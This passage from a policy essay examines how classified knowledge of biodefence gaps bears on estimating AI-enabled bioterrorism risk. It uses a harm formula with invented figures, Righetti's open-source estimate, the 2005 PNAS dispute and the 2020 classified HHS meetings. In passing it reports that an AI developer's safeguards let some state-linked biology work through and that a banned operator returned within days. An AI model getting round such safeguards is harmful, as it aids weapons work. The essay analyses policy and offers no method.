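Anthropic also has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions. It argues that developers should verify users' identities, keep records of their activity and offer advanced biology only through programmes for trusted users. It was already restricting biology on its newest models, so it would gain if competitors had to do the same. But it also admitted that its safeguards had let some of the work through and that one banned operator was back within days. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left that out, so the admissions make the account more believable, although they don't allow anyone to check it.

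The figure of 35 is the report's closest measure of how common such research is. Readers can't turn it into a rate without the number of accounts searched, or tell how many cases Anthropic missed without knowing how it identified state institutions. The five cases don't show how common the research is either, because the company chose the most notable ones.

Anthropic claims that AI providers will see things about real-world threats that "even governments" do not. This is plausible in some cases, since an intelligence agency might spend years trying to obtain a draft research proposal that a scientist uploads to a chatbot for editing. But a company sees only what people type, not what happens in their laboratories. As Anthropic notes, most of the Soviet scientists at Biopreparat did not know the purpose of their own work, so a complete record of their questions might have looked harmless.

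The record also has a large gap because it doesn't cover what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Guerra told RAND that once developers release such a model, they can't enforce safety controls on it or see what people ask it. If users banned by Anthropic move to downloaded models, Anthropic's data will show fewer suspicious users even if there are just as many overall.

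These records fit poorly into the old system of secrecy. The government can't classify a company's own usage data unless it gains ownership or control of them. But if the company sends them to an agency, the agency's analysis may be classified from the day it is written. Part of a case may then appear in a company's report while the government's view of the same case stays classified for decades, so outsiders can't put the two together.

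### Whether a sound verdict needs cleared experts

Supporters of cleared testing can argue that because nobody can try out an attack plan, the accuracy of a verdict depends on how well the graders know what works. Governments have kept the best evidence about that secret, especially on production and delivery. Adding more uncleared graders doesn't help, because they have all read the same open literature and will tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging only removes errors that differ between graders.

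This argument becomes stronger as models improve. In 2023, models mostly repeated what was already online, so an expert with a search engine could check their answers. A model that combines public facts into something new may produce answers that no public source can confirm. The worst mistake would be to declare such a model safe because the graders did not recognise a correct answer, and if its weights were released, it could not be recalled.

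The opposing argument is that a developer can probably decide whether to add safeguards without classified information. The company needs to know whether its model gives people more help than they already have. If graders misjudge plans written with and without the model in the same way, the comparison between them is still roughly right. A company can also act without a precise estimate of the danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they couldn't rule out a serious risk, and classified information would probably not have changed their decisions.

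People on this side can also cite past cases. Secret evidence did not prevent the errors over Iraq or in DHS's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, and secrecy probably made both harder to correct. The history of weapons programmes suggests that the main obstacles were skill and organisation, which outsiders can study. If a published test is wrong, critics can show where. A cleared expert's verdict may carry more authority than it deserves because nobody else is allowed to see the reasons for it.

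For most decisions about safeguards, the second argument is more convincing. A developer that waits for cleared graders may lose months and get an answer it can't use. The first argument is stronger for claiming that a model is safe or estimating the chance that a plan would succeed. Both depend on the plan's absolute quality, and shared ignorance distorts judgments of absolute quality most. The first argument also matters more for state laboratories than for novices, because a state may already have unpublished knowledge of its own.

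To find out how much the disagreement matters in practice, CAISI or the British institute could give the same 200 answers to two groups of experts, one with access to secret research and one without, and publish only how often they disagreed and in which direction. If the groups agreed on 190 answers, grading without secret research would be good enough for most purposes. If the experts with access rated 60 answers much more dangerous than the others did, developers would have a strong reason to distrust their own tests. Either result would be assessment knowledge that could be published with very little benefit to an attacker.

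## What secret knowledge of defence gaps adds to a risk estimate

Experts could agree about every step of an attack plan and still disagree about how many people it would harm, because the toll also depends on how quickly doctors notice the outbreak, whether they have effective treatments and how well officials organise the response. A defence gap is a point where detection, treatment or response would do less than people expect. Governments publish a good deal about their defences but usually keep the details of specific gaps secret.

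### Why governments hide gaps

Unlike a natural epidemic, an attacker can learn about a gap in defences and plan to exploit it. The attacker could use the information at once, while officials may need years to close the gap, for example by developing a drug. The 2009 White House order therefore lets officials classify the vulnerabilities of "protection services" and other systems that matter to national security.

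Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, argues that uncertainty about defences might deter some attackers altogether. He cites research on a hidden transmitter that helps police trace stolen cars. A visible steering-wheel lock mostly sends the thief to the next car, but the transmitter reduced theft overall because thieves knew that some cars had one and couldn't tell which. If uncertainty works the same way on attackers, governments should advertise that they have defences and hide where these are weak. The evidence comes from car thieves, though, and someone planning mass murder may care less about the risk of failure.

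Laura Donohue, a law professor whom Boyd quotes, disagrees, arguing that people are entitled to know when precautions are missing and that censorship relieves governments and companies of pressure to act. Boyd replies that publicity often doesn't get weaknesses fixed. In one case from outside biology, government investigators found that a weakness they had reported publicly was still there four years later. But their second investigation forced the responsible agency to act, which partly supports Donohue's view.

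Knowledge of a gap also goes out of date faster than knowledge of how to make a weapon. An attacker may still be able to use a production file from 1969, but not a gap that officials closed last year. The 2009 order lets an official tie declassification to an event instead of a date, so a finding could in principle become public once the gap is closed.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials obey this rule, because a gap may be both a real vulnerability and an embarrassment to the people who left it open.

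### How much is public anyway

Auditors publish some of what outsiders would want to know. For its 2017 review of biodefence, GAO read the classified bioterrorism risk assessments, interviewed officials at five agencies and published a report. It described which agency was responsible for which part of the country's defences, and concluded that the agencies could share resources better and needed more help choosing between competing uses of their budgets. These criticisms concern the whole system, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from them.

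Budgets also reveal priorities. The president's proposal for fiscal year 2018 would have closed NBACC, the government's threat characterization laboratory. GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) expected to save $37.6 million that year and wanted about $9.3 million to continue some of the threat research elsewhere. An outsider could learn these amounts without learning what the laboratory had found.

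Commissions and universities add a lot more. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) consulted current and former senior officials for *Deterrence by Resilience*, a book-length Harvard study with separate chapters on detecting an outbreak, finding out who caused it, responding and recovering. They used the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of the country's disease monitoring. Governments can't classify an experience that everyone lived through. A pandemic is an imperfect guide to how defences would cope with a deliberate attack, but it tests the same hospitals and officials.

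An outside assessor can therefore judge reasonably well how strong a country's defences are overall. The assessor mostly lacks information about how those defences would perform against a particular agent or kind of attack.

### A formula and an invented example

A simple formula shows where this missing information enters an estimate:

**expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success, given the defences**

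"Success" here means that an attacker exposes people to a harmful agent. Police work that stops an attacker lowers the chance of success, while early detection and treatment reduce the harm.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is one attempt a year, and a successful attack would cause 10,000 casualties if the defences did nothing. Two assessors agree that an AI system raises the chance of success from 1.0% to 1.5%. One relies on open sources and assumes that the defences let through 40% of the potential harm. The other has seen secret data on gaps in the defences and assumes 60%.

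| | Open sources | Secret data |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per successful attack | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Expected casualties a year without AI | 40 | 60 |
| Expected casualties a year with AI | 60 | 90 |
| Increase due to AI | 20 | 30 |
| Ratio of harm with AI to harm without it | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both assessors find that AI makes the expected harm 1.5 times as large. Each assessor divides the estimate with AI by the estimate without it, and the share that the defences let through cancels out because it appears in both. But the second assessor's casualty estimates are 50% higher than the first's.

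This is why an uplift trial can be informative even if nobody involved has a security clearance. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends this kind of comparison, measuring how a model changes a credible route to harm. The researchers have to describe the attacker's starting point well, but they can often leave out the state of the country's defences.

### Thresholds and spending

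The secret figure matters more when a decision depends on the amount of harm. Suppose, in the invented example, that a government requires stronger safeguards on any AI system that adds more than 25 expected casualties a year. The system would need these safeguards under the second assessor's estimate of 30 but not under the first assessor's estimate of 20.

Spending decisions can differ in the same way. A programme that halved the harm getting past the defences would prevent 30 casualties a year by the first assessor's estimate and 45 by the second's. If the government would pay up to $1 million to prevent one casualty, a $40 million-a-year programme would be worth funding only on the second estimate. With the secret data, officials could also see which defence to spend the money on, and that may be more useful to them than a more accurate total.

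Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a real estimate of this kind from open evidence. He works at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, and his model covers one narrow danger, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. It has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of training;
- the share of them who could do the technical work;
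- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the deaths that would follow.

He chose values using past cases, interviews with specialists and a forecasting survey. He considered a hypothetical future AI system that helped a great deal with both laboratory work and planning. In his central estimate, this system would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

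Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at roughly $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. His central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold for that definition. If secret data showed that the defences would let through a third less harm than he assumed, the estimate would drop to about $67 billion, below that threshold.

But experts using no secret information can disagree by more than that. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, or some $50 billion at the same value per death. Righetti's own 90 per cent range for deaths with the AI system runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a roughly 250-fold difference. A correction of the size in the invented example would narrow that range very little. Secret data would change the estimate much only if a gap were far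 worse, or a defence far better, than outsiders suppose.

The other parts of the formula are often harder to estimate. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data and the role of tacit knowledge made it difficult to set credible baselines for AI's effect. An assessor who doesn't know whether the chance of success starts at 1.0% or 0.1% faces a tenfold uncertainty that data on defence gaps can't reduce.

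### When AI helps with what the defences miss

The ratio stays the same only if AI leaves the defences' performance unchanged. An AI system might help most with a kind of attack that the defences are bad at stopping. In the invented example, suppose that the system raises the chance of success from 1.0% to 1.5% and also shifts attackers towards a kind of attack that the defences let through 90% of the time, up from 60%. Expected casualties then rise from 60 a year to 135, a ratio of 2.25, but a researcher who measured only the chance of success would report 1.5.

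The risk estimate can also be too high. If an AI system mainly improves plans for an attack that the defences would stop almost completely, a large measured uplift may add hardly any harm.

Righetti's central estimates assume that the authorities would stop the same share of capable people whether or not the AI system was available, although he lists help with evading defences among the abilities that a future system might have. This assumption keeps the model simple, but it is probably the one that someone with secret knowledge could improve most.

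Developers can't test for this problem unless they know where the gaps are, and officials have good reason not to tell them. Government testers could check whether a model's help is concentrated on a known gap and ask the developer for a broad restriction that covers it, without explaining why.

### The paper of 2005

In May 2005 the US health department, HHS, asked the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences to withhold a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University about a risk to the food supply. ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called the request unprecedented. The journal took the paper off its schedule on 27 May, three days before it was due to appear online, and discussed it with officials for several weeks. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal published it on 28 June without substantive changes.

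The department argued that the paper would guide terrorists. Its spokesman, Marc Wolfson, was concerned about how the paper packaged its information, and pointed out that the department, not the academy, would have to deal with the consequences. His concern about packaging has some merit, because US secrecy rules also recognise that a collection of harmless facts can be sensitive, though they apply to government information and this was a university paper.

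Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, replied in an editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005), that much of the information was already public and that open analysis of terrorism could make the country safer. Scientists criticise published work and build on it, so an analysis becomes more reliable over time. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2005) reported that he also objected to sharing the results with only a few officials, because many people who could use them would be left uninformed. Wein added that publication would let the public pressure policymakers who had been slow to act.

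The discussions also changed the estimate, because the officials' secret knowledge of defences pointed towards a lower risk. Alberts told Fox News that officials had informed the academy of improvements in protection since the attacks of 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper suggested. In the formula, Wein and Liu had probably overestimated how much the defences would let through.

Alberts could tell readers this without explaining how the protection worked or how much difference it made. Officials might have passed the information on sooner. Wein said he had discussed the paper with several departments the previous autumn and then sent it to a health official who asked to see it, but heard nothing back. If someone had replied, the authors could have adjusted their estimate before the journal accepted the paper.

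The academy had the stronger case on the whole, because many of the people in companies and local government who could reduce the risk had no clearances. But Wein's claim about public pressure is hard to test, since officials and companies may have made later improvements for other reasons. Elisa Harris, a security specialist at the University of Maryland, thought the dispute showed that the journals' 2003 joint statement was too vague and that editors needed real guidelines. Alberts suggested the paper as a case study for the NSABB, the new advisory board on dual-use research, which first met two days after publication.

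### The closed meetings of 2020

The 2005 dispute was about whether outsiders should know of a weakness. During the COVID-19 pandemic, secrecy reportedly kept the government's own experts out of discussions about the response.

*White House told federal health agency to classify coronavirus deliberations* (Roston and Taylor, 2020), a Reuters report, cited four Trump administration officials who said the National Security Council had ordered HHS to treat top-level meetings about the virus as classified. Since mid-January, officials had held dozens of these discussions in a secure room at the department, on subjects including the scope of infections, quarantines and travel restrictions. Staff without clearances could not attend, and one official said "some very critical people" were among those excluded.

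One of those excluded was a senior department lawyer who specialised in quarantine. The others did not get his advice until a later, unclassified meeting. Health secretary Alex Azar and his chief of staff had resisted the classification, according to the sources.

The sources disagreed about why the discussions were classified. One had heard it was because they concerned China. If officials were discussing intelligence from China, that could have justified closing part of a meeting, but hardly a whole discussion of quarantine law. Another official thought the aim was to limit the number of participants and prevent leaks. Under the secrecy order, officials may not classify information for convenience.

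John Ullyot, a spokesman for the National Security Council, said that the council had insisted on "radical transparency" from the first day. He noted that meetings of the president's coronavirus task force were unclassified, but did not answer questions about the meetings at HHS. The officials who complained were anonymous and could not describe what had happened in the room, so outsiders can't judge how much damage the exclusions did. The four officials said that the secrecy had hampered the response, while Roston and Taylor wrote more cautiously that it had "potentially delayed" the response.

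If the account is right, secrecy can increase the harm in the formula. A government that hides a gap from an attacker may make an attack less likely to succeed, but if it also hides the problem from its own lawyers and doctors, they will respond more slowly and more people may fall ill. When the pandemic began, there was no enemy who could exploit what was said in the meetings, so closing them probably had little benefit.

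### Passing on a conclusion without the secret

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues against treating decisions about disclosure as a simple choice between openness and secrecy. Officials can often release a conclusion about a defence gap while keeping the details of the gap secret.

A government can give clearances to a panel of outside experts, let them examine the secret data and publish their verdict. The National Research Council reviewed DHS's first bioterrorism risk assessment in roughly this way and found serious mistakes. The meetings of 2020 suggest that governments should choose and clear these experts before an emergency, and include lawyers and hospital managers as well as scientists. Readers still have to trust the panel, so its members should come from several institutions and be free to publish their disagreements.

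Officials can also write an unclassified summary. The 2009 order already requires them, whenever practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate annex or to prepare a version with the lowest classification possible. A useful summary would state at least whether secret data make the risk higher or lower than open sources suggest, and roughly by how much. In 2005 Alberts said only whether the risk was higher or lower, but that still helped readers interpret the paper.

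Some people need more than a summary. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes secure platforms with several levels of access and a record of who has used the data. Somebody has to run such a system, and Ken Berns, a member of the NSABB, recalled in *One Study, Two Paths* that when the board wanted a channel for the H5N1 influenza papers in 2012, "no agency was willing to take it on".

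The UK government publishes ranges instead of figures in its *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment. Since 2023 it has based the register directly on the classified document, and it said that year that it leaves information out only for a specific reason, such as national security. It omits some highly sensitive subjects altogether. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains that each risk gets a likelihood from one of five bands and an impact score from 1 to 5. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the assessments.

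The Record reported that the 2023 edition put the chance of a larger chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack at 1 to 5 per cent and rated its impact as catastrophic. A hospital can use this estimate to compare the danger with that of a power failure. But the estimate covers all four kinds of weapon together, so a reader can't work out the figure for biological weapons alone.

Such wide bands can also hide a change caused by AI. The register assesses malicious risks over two years. With the invented figures used earlier, the chance of at least one successful attack in that time would rise from about 2% to 3%, which stays within one band. Righetti's much larger increase, from about 0.3% to 2%, would move the risk up one band. The register is therefore good for general planning and for noticing large changes, but poor for tracking gradual ones.

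Officials can give more precise bounds if they design them for a particular decision. Suppose an agency stated that the defences in the invented example let through between 30% and 70% of the potential harm. The AI system would then add between 15 and 35 casualties a year. A developer with a threshold of 10 could act without learning anything more. The range is too wide for a threshold of 25, but a cleared official could still say whether the true figure was above or below 25.

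Officials would have to limit the number of such answers. Each one can halve the range of possible values, so five well-chosen questions could narrow a figure between 0 and 100 per cent to a range of about three percentage points. The government could avoid this by agreeing on one threshold in advance and answering once for each new assessment. Developers would get the answer they needed, and an attacker who read it would still not know where the gap was.
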